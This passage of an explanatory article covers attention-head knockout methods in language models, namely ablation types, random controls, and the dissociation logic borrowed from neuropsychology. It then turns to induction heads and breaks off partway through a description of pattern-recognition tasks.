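# Attention-head knockouts as evidence that language models have separate abilities

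## Attention heads and how they are removed

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer contains small parallel units called attention heads. Since about 2019, researchers have been switching off some of these heads in trained models and measuring which abilities fail. They call this an ablation, or a knockout, a term from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to see what goes wrong in the organism. If the loss of a few heads destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the model. How far that inference holds depends on what a head is, how researchers switch it off, and what they compare the damage with.

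### What a head does

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

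The heads of a layer run side by side, and each has two separable jobs. The query-key part settles where to look: the head compares a vector computed from the current token (the query) with vectors computed from that token and every earlier one (the keys) and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The output-value part settles what to write: which information the head takes from the tokens with high weights, and in what form it adds that information to the residual stream. As a formula, with x_j for the residual stream at token j and A_ij for the weight that token i gives to token j:

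output of the head at token i = Σ_j A_ij · (W_O W_V x_j)

Training fixes the matrices W_V and W_O, while the weights A change with every prompt.

For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the last step to three heads in the upper layers. The query-key parts of these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and their output-value parts raise the score of whatever name the heads attend to.

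GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, and InternLM2-20B has 48 layers of 48 heads, or 2,304. Knocking out 1% of the heads in Llama-3-8B therefore means removing about ten.

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can remove one head's term and leave the others unchanged. This is easy to get wrong in code. Most software joins the heads' intermediate results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix, which mixes them. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that a natural way of coding "zero out head h", which overwrites a slice of the layer's output, does not remove a head, because after the mixing each slice contains part of every head's contribution. The head's intermediate result has to be zeroed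 before the multiplication.

### Ways to disable a head

Removing an attention head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement changes the result. In a made-up example, suppose a head adds 2 units to the residual stream on the prompt being studied and an average of 1.5 units over a large sample of other text. Replacing its output with zero changes it by 2 units, while replacing it with the average changes it by 0.5.

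Zero ablation replaces the head's output of 2 with 0, which removes all of it. Mean ablation replaces it with the mean, 1.5, which removes only 0.5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, describes any head's output as the sum of a constant part (here 1.5) and a part specific to the prompt (here 0.5). Zero ablation deletes both parts, and mean ablation deletes only the prompt-specific part.

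Whether zero or mean ablation is the better choice depends on what the constant part of a head's output does. Later layers may rely on it as a fixed offset, in which case removing it with zero ablation can cause damage that has little to do with anything the head worked out about the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they point out that 0 is an arbitrary value. Mean ablation has the opposite weakness, because it preserves anything the head does in the same way on every text in the reference sample, even if the task depends on it.

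The choice of reference text also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the one about Mary and John, but with three unrelated names. The replacement therefore kept information about the grammar but not the repetition of a name. Averaging over sentences like the original would have kept both, because one name occurs twice in all of them.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, and repeats this over many prompts. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), mean ablation inserts the average output once, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different outputs. In the invented example, the head writes 1, 1.5 and 2 units on three other prompts, and the model needs at least 1.25 units to answer correctly. Mean ablation inserts 1.5, so the model still answers correctly. Resampling makes it answer wrongly in one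 draw out of three, and zero ablation makes it answer wrongly every time.

Practitioners disagree about which ablation method to use. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) rates mean ablation as slightly more principled than zero ablation, but recommends replacing activations with those from an altered prompt over either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation because both keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. *Thinking Sparks!* keeps zero ablation because the variants of mean ablation it tried often failed to separate one group of heads from another. It treats a large loss under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads in some way.

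*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) estimates how much of the measured damage comes from the choice of replacement value. It separates deletion, the loss of a head's information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers because it resembles information about a different prompt or is unlike anything in the model's training. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage, and they proved that no replacement that ignores the prompt does less. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the damage from this constant for the median component (heads and MLPs together) was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. By their estimate, most of the damage that the usual methods measure on a typical component is an artifact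 of the replacement.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both methods on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Zero ablation caused a 40.6% drop on GSM8K, and mean ablation caused a 36.3% drop. On plain arithmetic, the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%, respectively.

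All of these methods replace a head's whole output. Attention knockout, from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), cuts only chosen links between tokens. Before the model turns match scores into weights, the researcher sets the score for one pair of tokens to minus infinity. The weight becomes zero, so the later token gets nothing directly from the earlier one in that layer. Geva and colleagues did this to every head in a window of layers (nine of 48 in GPT-2's largest version, five of 28 in GPT-J), cutting the link from the end of a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" to the words naming its subject. Cutting it in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%.

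In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) applied the block inside individual heads, and only to the links for which they had picked those heads. This guards against misjudging why removing a head hurts performance, since a head may do several things and the cause may not be the behavior that led the researchers to pick it.

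### Choosing which heads to remove

Llama-3-8B has about nine trillion possible sets of five attention heads. That is too many to test, so researchers first rank the heads and then remove the top-ranked ones.

One way is to rank by attention pattern. The researcher feeds the model a text built so that the behavior of interest shows up in the weights, and scores each head by how much weight it puts on the right tokens. Crosbie and Shutova used random tokens, repeated, so their ranking owed nothing to the tasks on which they later tested the knockouts. (The scores that define each type of head come with that type in later sections.)

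The other way is to rank heads by measured causal effect. The simplest version removes each head in turn and records the loss. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt that makes it fail, inserts one head's output from a run on the intact prompt, and records how far the correct answer recovers. Testing every head this way takes many runs, so researchers also use shortcuts that estimate every head's effect from gradients, the same quantities that training uses. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared one shortcut with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, and the two agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads.

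Ranking heads by pattern often gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of removing them, so a high pattern score does little more than mark a head as a candidate for testing. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), none of six measures of heads' attention and output singled out a head in layer 30 that the researchers found to be important only by ablating it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, scored heads for a copying pattern, then disabled them one at a time and measured the change in the model's fit to human reading times. In Pythia-70M, a model with 48 heads, disabling high-scoring heads also had larger effects on the fit to one reading corpus. In the tiny GPT-2 models that they trained, the relation was mostly reversed. *Which Attention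 Heads are like the Human Head?* ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled recordings of human brain activity, as well as by other scores. Removing heads in order of their resemblance to brain activity did less damage than removing them in the order of the other scores.

If the same prompts are used both to pick the heads whose removal does the most damage and to measure that damage, chance fluctuations inflate the result. Huang therefore ranked all 144 heads of a model on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.974), which suggests that noise was a small problem in that model, though it may be a larger one in others.

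### How little most heads matter

Two papers from 2019 showed that most knockouts do not do great damage, so the ones that do are interesting. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used an English-to-French translation model and zeroed each of the 96 heads in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. They then ranked all of the model's heads with a gradient-based score and removed them starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model without noticeably hurting performance, and 40% in a BERT model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

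Performance fell steeply when larger shares of the heads were removed. Some layers were also far more sensitive than others. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the last of the layers that connect the translation to its source, the score dropped by 13.56 points from 36.05.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further, removing 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and losing 0.15 points on the same kind of score. On film subtitles, they kept only four heads and lost 0.25 points. The last heads they removed were the specialized ones, which attended to a neighboring word or to a grammatically related one, such as the subject of a verb. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they removed heads, so the remaining heads could take over the work. Removing the same 38 heads without this training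 would probably have lowered the score more.

Both papers study small models and report a single overall score per task. The pattern also seems to hold in a much larger model, OPT-66B. Crosbie and Shutova cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed up to 70% of its heads with little decline in performance. If a model still works without hundreds of its heads but loses most of its arithmetic ability when five are removed, that difference needs explaining. If removing a head has no effect, that is weaker evidence that the head was unused, because other heads can make up for its loss (self-repair, the subject of a later section).

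### Matched random controls

Most heads matter little on average, but that average is a poor baseline for a particular set of heads in a particular model. A better baseline is a matched random control, which knocks out the same number of randomly chosen heads, from the same layers if possible. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that knocking out five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K by about 6%, with a spread nearly as large, and did not lower it on arithmetic. Knocking out the five selected heads caused drops of 40.6% and 60.2% respectively, so the effect depends on which five heads are removed.

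Random control heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads, because heads of one type tend to cluster at certain depths and removing heads does more damage at some depths than at others. Crosbie and Shutova matched the layers exactly. For three chosen heads in layer 24, they picked three random heads from layer 24. Exact matching is impossible when a layer has too few other heads left for the control. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128, 256 and then 512 heads (about 7%, 13% and 27% of the total) from a reasoning model. At 512, the chosen heads made up more than half of some late layers, so the control had to include some of them.

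The number of random sets also matters because it limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 21, or about 0.05, which requires the chosen heads to do more damage than every random set. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text, starting with 20 sets matched by layer and 20 matched by both layer and how much the heads attended to the image. One group of heads did more damage than every set matched on both, but not every set matched by layer alone, so the result depended on which control was used. The study later drew 250 layer-matched sets for two of its tests. Huang drew 1,000, and the five top-ranked heads did more damage than both the purely random and the layer-matched sets (p = 0.001, about as low as 1,000 draws allow).

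No control helps if the intact model already fails at the task, because its score is near zero and can't fall much further. Huang had this problem with arithmetic and recommends a continuous measure instead of right-or-wrong accuracy. *Thought Anchors* avoided it by using only mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

Controls matched by number and layer do not match the size of the disturbance. Removing a head with an unusually large output could do more damage than removing its random counterparts simply because it changes the input to later layers more. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied this in image classifiers, removing whole blocks rather than single heads. They compared each removal with a sham that added a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but with its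 components shuffled so that it no longer corresponded to anything the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real removals and the shams reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, within 0.05 percentage points on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real removals reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shams. Whether heads in language models behave more like the first case or the second is an open question.

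## What a single and a double dissociation show

A matched random control can show that it matters which heads a researcher removes, but not that the ability that fails and the one that survives depend on different parts of the model, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem decades earlier when studying brain injuries, and the terms "single dissociation" and "double dissociation" come from their work.

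### The two patterns

Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber considered what this finding shows, and Davies (2010) reconstructs his argument in *Double Dissociation*. Suppose the same damage leaves the sense of touch intact. The temporal lobes may still serve both senses, with vision the first to fail after an injury, so the result doesn't show that they serve vision in particular.

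Teuber took this possibility seriously partly because of Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley reported that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, anywhere in the cortex, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50% did not affect its habit of running a simpler one. Few people would conclude from this that rats have separate brain systems for complex and simple mazes.

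Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion (an area of damage) that produces the reverse result. With two tasks, the definitions are:

- Single dissociation: lesion A impairs Task 2 and leaves Task 1 intact.
- Double dissociation: lesion A impairs Task 2 and leaves Task 1 intact, and lesion B, in a different place, impairs Task 1 and leaves Task 2 intact.

For attention heads, the lesions are knockouts of two different sets of heads in the same model. In knockout A, Task 2 tests the target ability and Task 1 tests the spared ability, and in knockout B the tasks' roles are reversed.

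Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study how the mind is organized more than how the brain is, later dropped the requirement that the lesions be in different places. Their best-known pair of patients comes from research on memory. Surgeons had removed parts of both temporal lobes from one of them, known as H.M. He could still repeat six digits forward and five backward but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more.

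After a head injury, a second patient, K.F., could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. Tim Shallice, who later set out the logic of dissociations in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), recalled telling the colleague who first described K.F. to him that such a case was "theoretically impossible". The theory could explain the single dissociation in H.M., but not the double dissociation that H.M. and K.F. formed together.

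### From the damage to separate parts

The argument from a double dissociation to separate parts has four steps.

1. Lesion A impairs Task 2, so Task 2 depends on something that lesion A damaged.
2. Lesion B leaves Task 2 intact, so Task 2 probably does not depend on what lesion B damaged.
3. Lesion B impairs Task 1, so Task 1 is not simply the hardier task. Its survival after lesion A is therefore evidence that it does not depend on what lesion A damaged.
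4. Task 2 therefore depends on something that Task 1 does not need. The same reasoning with the lesions exchanged gives something that Task 1 depends on and Task 2 does not need.

A single dissociation provides only lesion A, so the third step is missing.

The argument also relies on background assumptions, and Davies lists three. The first is that the mind has somewhat independent components. The second is that damage can remove or impair components but cannot add new ones or reorganize the rest. The third is that everyone had the same components before injury, which the argument needs because the two lesions are usually in two different people.

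Even if all of this holds, the conclusion does not follow with certainty. Teuber called a double dissociation "conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that it is logically insufficient. Davies treats the conclusion that there are separate parts as an inference to the best explanation, in which the evidence favors one theory without ruling out the others. Most of the dispute since then has been about which rival theories remain.

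### How one resource produces a single dissociation

Many people who can walk normally can hardly run at all. Chater and Ganis (1991) use this example to show that a dissociation need not involve separate parts, because running and walking use the same bodily structures and running demands more of them. Shallice's example was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. He called this kind of result a resource artifact.

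A single dissociation can appear even when both tasks depend on the same resource. Suppose a language model has 100 units of a resource that every task uses. Task 1 needs 40 units for a full score and Task 2 needs 80, and below those levels each score falls in proportion to the units available.

| Units left after the knockout | Task 1 score | Task 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (intact model) | 100 | 100 |
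| 60 | 100 | 75 |
| 40 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 |

If a researcher tested only a knockout that left 40 units, Task 2 would lose half its score and Task 1 would lose nothing. This is a single dissociation, even though both tasks use the same resource. In a transformer, that resource could be something general, such as how much information from the early layers reaches the late ones. Multi-step arithmetic could easily need more of that information than completing a common phrase does.

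Chater later argued that even a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories if whole classes of models cannot reproduce it. A single dissociation is also harder to explain away when the surviving task is the more fragile one. If random knockouts usually damage Task 1 more than Task 2, but knocking out one particular set of heads destroys Task 2 and spares Task 1, then a shared resource that Task 2 needs more of is a poor explanation. The random knockouts provide some of the evidence that the missing lesion B would have provided.

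### What a crossed pattern excludes

Two opposite dissociations do not always show that two tasks rely on separate abilities, because they can arise when both tasks depend on one resource. In an example based on one of Shallice's, Task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while Task 2 declines steadily. Moderate damage therefore impairs Task 2 more, and severe damage impairs Task 1 more.

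| | Task 1 score | Task 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100 | 100 |
| Knockout A, 60 units left | 95 | 60 |
| Knockout B, 20 units left | 5 | 20 |

After knockout A the model does better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and after knockout B it does better on Task 2 than on Task 1. But knockout B is simply more severe, leaving lower scores than A on both tasks. The relevant comparison is between the knockouts on the same task. The pattern would be crossed if knockout B had left a score of 5 on Task 1 and 90 on Task 2, because A would then have left the higher score on Task 1 (95 against 5) and B the higher score on Task 2 (90 against 60).

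One quantity cannot produce a crossed pattern if both scores rise with it. The proof is short. Let p be the amount that a knockout leaves, and let g₁(p) and g₂(p) be the scores on the two tasks. Assume that neither score ever falls as p rises. Knockout A leaves p_A and knockout B leaves p_B, and one of these amounts must be no larger than the other. Suppose it is p_A:

p_A ≤ p_B, therefore g₁(p_A) ≤ g₁(p_B) and g₂(p_A) ≤ g₂(p_B).

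If p_A is the smaller amount, knockout A cannot leave the higher score on either task. If p_B is smaller, the same holds for knockout B. Either way, A cannot leave the higher score on one task and B on the other.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the curves or on comparing scores from different tasks. That is useful for language models, where 60% on a multiple-choice test is hardly comparable to 60% on a translation test.

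Real scores are noisy, so both differences in a crossed pattern have to be larger than chance would produce. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) proposes statistical criteria for dissociations in single patients, including a significant difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks. Davies points out that even when the difference within each patient is significant, one of the comparisons between patients can still be inconclusive. Suppose that scores above 90 count as intact, and that knockouts A and B leave scores of 91 and 88 on Task 1. The first score counts as intact and the second as impaired, although the difference between them may be noise.

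The proof also requires both scores to rise with the same quantity, and they don't always do so. Davies describes simulations by Christopher Kello and colleagues in which changing a single number in a trained neural network, a multiplier on the input to its internal units, produced both halves of a double dissociation. Lowering the multiplier favored new items that followed the general rule, and raising it favored exceptions that the network had learned one by one.

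In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued against inferring separate processes from dissociations, because one process can produce both single and double dissociations. They also objected to assuming that a lesion or an experimental change affects only one process, an assumption they thought most psychologists would reject. They proposed looking instead for a reversed association, which requires at least two comparisons, one in which both scores change in the same direction and one in which they change in opposite directions. A single underlying variable could produce either pattern, but not both if each score only rises or only falls as that variable increases.

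Dunn and Kirsner returned to the subject in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), and Kadlec and van Rooij worked out which assumptions support which conclusions in their commentary *Beyond Existence* (2003). If both scores rise with the underlying quantity, a crossed pattern is enough to reject a single process. If researchers know only that each score either always rises or always falls with that quantity, but not which, they need a reversed association to reject a single process.

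Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that neither result proves the processes independent, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner had claimed. In a variant of Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, one process, p₁, determines the other by p₂ = −p₁². One score is p₁ + p₂ and the other is p₂. As p₁ grows from 0 to 1, the second score falls throughout, while the first rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. This is a reversed association, although p₁ determines both scores. So the patterns can rule out a single process without showing that the two processes can vary independently.

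### Double dissociations without a part for each task

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, objected on different grounds. He damaged a neural network that read words through their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough meaning from a word's spelling, and a feedback loop then refined it. Every connection took part in reading both abstract and concrete words. Yet removing 20% of the first set severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the connections in the loop impaired the reading of concrete words more.

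Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words do, so training gave the network's feedback loop a stronger pull toward their exact meanings. The loop could then correct a poor first approximation of a concrete word. Concrete words therefore relied more on the loop, while abstract words relied more on the pathway that produced the first approximation.

The single-resource proof does not apply here, because there are two resources. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) attributes the apparent conflict between Plaut's result and the claim that networks without modules cannot produce double dissociations mostly to terminology. That seems right but incomplete. The network did have two parts with different jobs, but neither job was "concrete words" or "abstract words". If knocking out one set of heads destroys copying and spares translation, and knocking out another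 does the reverse, the two sets probably contribute different things, but this doesn't establish that either contribution should be called "copying" or "translation".

Some double dissociations occur without two pathways. Shallice gave the example of two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. Each can see where the other cannot, but we would not conclude that the two places belong to separate systems. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple electrical system that did have modules, and concluded in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

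Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and described them as the tails of a bell curve. Davies reports a later study in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a score as intact if it was at least 95% of the undamaged network's, and as impaired if it was at most 50%. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 of the damaged networks, and the reverse was true in one.

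Davies replies that this makes the double dissociation possible without separate routes, but very unlikely. He puts its probability in the single-route network at about 1.3 in a million, which matches the chance that two lesions drawn at random from the 13,720 would form an opposite pair. How much the evidence should change anyone's mind follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = (probability of the pattern with two routes ÷ probability with one route) × odds before

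If random damage to a two-route network produced opposite pairs more often than 1.3 times in a million, finding such a pair would favor two routes, though perhaps not enough to outweigh other evidence for a single route. The calculation also assumes that the researcher picked two lesions at random. Someone who searches all 13,720 lesions and reports the best pair is certain to find a double dissociation in this network, so the result would not be evidence for separate routes.

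Bullinaria is more confident that networks without modules rarely show double dissociations. He reviews work with Chater from 1995 which concluded that only single dissociations occur in networks that spread their processing over all their units. Such networks learn regular items more easily than irregular ones, and damage destroys the regular items less easily. He allows two exceptions. In very small networks, single units can act as modules. Damage to a whole network can also produce a strong double dissociation between irregular items that were common in training and regular items that were rare. A double dissociation between two abilities of a language model might therefore reflect how often each occurred in its training text, which is seldom easy to find out.

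Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, argue against looking for dissociations because doing so already presupposes that the mind is modular. They also argue that the theories never settle on fixed criteria for a pure case, so each disputed patient only starts a search for a purer one. Their warning about criteria is fair, and researchers can address it by setting the criteria before the test.

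The charge of presupposition is weaker against methodologists who, like Davies, ask only that data from patients shift the balance between competing theories. The data from K.F. shifted it against the theory most people believed.

### What changes in a language model

Neuropsychologists have to study brain injuries as they occur. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists several possible artifacts, including differences between people before the injury, reorganization after it, and differences in the resources that tasks need. Head knockouts remove some of these problems.

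A researcher chooses exactly which heads to disable in a knockout, so Teuber's requirement of two different places is easy to meet. Plunkett and Bandelow, despite their doubts, grant that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the lesions do not overlap. Knockouts are also repeatable and reversible. A researcher can apply knockout A to a model, restore it completely by restoring the heads, and then apply knockout B. Both halves of the double dissociation then come from the same model, so nobody has to assume that two individuals were alike before the damage. That assumption is needed only when someone generalizes the result to other models.

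Knockout studies also have a better baseline than studies of brain injury. Clinicians rarely know how a patient performed before the injury, so they have to compare the patient with healthy people, often a small group. Researchers can test the intact model on the same questions as the damaged one. They can also remove one head, then five, then fifty, and run hundreds of random controls.

The assumption that damage only removes function is still in doubt. A language model with frozen weights cannot relearn anything after a knockout, but its remaining components can still compensate, which hides part of the loss. This is called self-repair.

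The problem of the 13,720 lesions is worse when experiments are quick to run. A researcher with a fast computer can score a great many sets of heads, and two of those sets may well form a double dissociation by chance.

### Six conditions for a sound result

For attention heads, these arguments lead to six conditions. The first five apply to any dissociation, and the sixth only to a double one.

1. The researchers choose the heads on data separate from the data in the final test. Otherwise they may be reporting the tails of a bell curve. Huang's split of the data is a simple way to do this.

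2. A matched random control does much less damage to the target ability than the chosen heads do. The researchers should report what the control does to the spared ability too, because this shows which of the two abilities is more fragile under ordinary damage.

3. The intact model scores well away from both floor and ceiling on both tasks. A perfect score is a problem for the spared ability in particular, since it can hide spare capacity. In the invented example with 100 units, Task 1 kept its perfect score until 60 of them were gone.

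4. The researchers report a curve over the number of heads removed, not a single knockout size. It helps to plot the score on one task against the score on the other for every knockout. If both scores rise with one resource, all the points fall on a single curve that never slopes downward, apart from noise. If the points for one set of heads lie clearly off the curve for another, a single resource cannot explain them.

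5. The effect transfers to new tasks that test the same ability. Heads that matter for one arithmetic test may matter because of the layout of its questions. If the knockout also damages arithmetic in word problems and in tables, and the spared ability survives in several formats as well, the names of the two abilities have more behind them.

6. For a double dissociation, the researchers also run the reverse knockout in the same model, and the scores cross. Each knockout leaves a clearly higher score than the other on the task that it is meant to spare. Two opposite single dissociations from two different models do not meet this condition, and neither do two knockouts of which one leaves lower scores on both tasks.

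## Induction heads and copying from context

Language models can copy text they have just read. If a model reads a string of random tokens twice, it predicts the second copy far better than the first. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in very small transformers to pairs of attention heads, and they named the later head of each pair an induction head. Copying is a convenient ability to test with knockouts, because a model could not have learned a particular random string in training and has no other way to predict it correctly.

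### How two heads copy a sequence

Suppose a model is given the text "green lamp near the green". From this context, the next word should be "lamp". An attention head at the last token could easily find the earlier "green", since the two tokens match, but copying that token would only produce "green" again. The head has to attend to the token after the first "green", which requires the output of a head in an earlier layer.

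This helper is a previous-token head. From every token it attends to the token just before, and it adds that token's identity to the residual stream. Each position then carries its own token and a mark for its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | green | lamp | near | the | green |
| Mark left by the previous-token head | none | green | lamp | near | the |

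The induction head works in a later layer, in three steps.

1. At position 5, its query encodes the current token, "green".
2. Its keys encode the marks, so the query matches position 2, where the mark is also "green". Most of the attention weight goes there.
3. Its output-value part reads the token at position 2 and raises the score of "lamp" as the next token.

The circuit works just as well for word pairs that never occurred in training, because it does not store a list of words that often go together. It needs two layers, because an earlier layer must add the marks before the induction head can use them.

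Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested that requirement by changing the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which does the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer transformers, which normally gain little from a long context, then learned to use it. Models with two or more layers learned to do so earlier in training than usual.

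Models can build the circuit in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head would attend from the last "green" back to the first one and copy its position, 1. The induction head would then add one to that position and attend to position 2. If a model has both mechanisms, knocking out its previous-token head may do little damage.

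### Scoring heads and scoring models

Researchers pick out induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They show the model a block of T random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measure how much weight a head puts on the token that followed the earlier occurrence. With A(i, j) for the weight that token i gives to token j:

prefix-matching score = average of A(i, i − T + 1) over the tokens i in the second copy

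A head that always attends to exactly the right token scores 1. Crosbie and Shutova used blocks of 50 random tokens, repeated four times, and averaged the scores over five such texts. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the best reached 0.98.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also required that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to. Crosbie and Shutova dropped this requirement because heads with little relevance also tend to copy, and they call the prefix-matching score a proxy for properly checking the mechanism.

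The token-loss difference describes the whole model. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69. Later tokens are usually easier to predict, because the model has more text to go on, so Olsson and colleagues compared two positions:

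token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

(They also subtract in the opposite order, so better models score lower.) A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Researchers use "in-context learning" for both the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy, which has caused some confusion. Few-shot accuracy measures performance on a particular task demonstrated in the prompt. The token-loss difference does not require choosing a task, but it also does not isolate any one behavior. A head that copies names in a novel will improve it, as will anything else that helps the model predict tokens late in a text.

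### The first knockouts

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at multiple points during training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. Some of the models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Over that window, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" on its later appearances in the opening of a Harry Potter novel. They also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" up to that point in the text.

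Induction heads need not cause the jump just because they appear at the same time. The jump could mark the point at which a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. For the largest models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots, so a coincidence in timing was less surprising.

Knockouts can separate these explanations. In the small models without MLPs, they showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from the induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues concluded that the heads contribute, but said they had only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of the effect. They did not run knockouts on the full-scale models.

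Their evidence was stronger for the small models partly because a transformer without MLPs is simple. Its token-loss difference must essentially be a sum of contributions from heads, so whatever disappears with a head can be credited to that head. In a model with MLPs, an MLP may process what a head wrote and produce much of the benefit itself. Removing the head then removes their joint effect, so the lost benefit no longer measures the head's own share. Two heads that do similar work can also hide each other's importance when researchers remove only one. The researchers had also worked out from the weights how a two-layer model without MLPs copies, and they saw no other mechanism that could explain the gain.

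For the large models they offered examples. In the 40-layer model they found heads that copied random sequences and so met the strict definition, but also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in an earlier English, French or German version of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", in which the number encodes the categories of the two words, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy word for word, but attention patterns alone cannot show that the model needs the heads. (Heads that copy the meaning of a word rather than its next token form a separate type, which a later section covers.)

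### Pattern recognition in Llama-3-8B

Two years later, Crosbie and Shutova knocked out attention heads in much larger models and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. Their simplest tasks use strings of letters. In the repetition task, the model sees strings such as "X H X H" labeled "Foo" and random strings such as "Z E W F" labeled "Bar", then has to label a new string. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can only learn the rule from the examples, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The recursion task uses strings like "V D D D", and the center-embedding task uses strings like "X B V B X".

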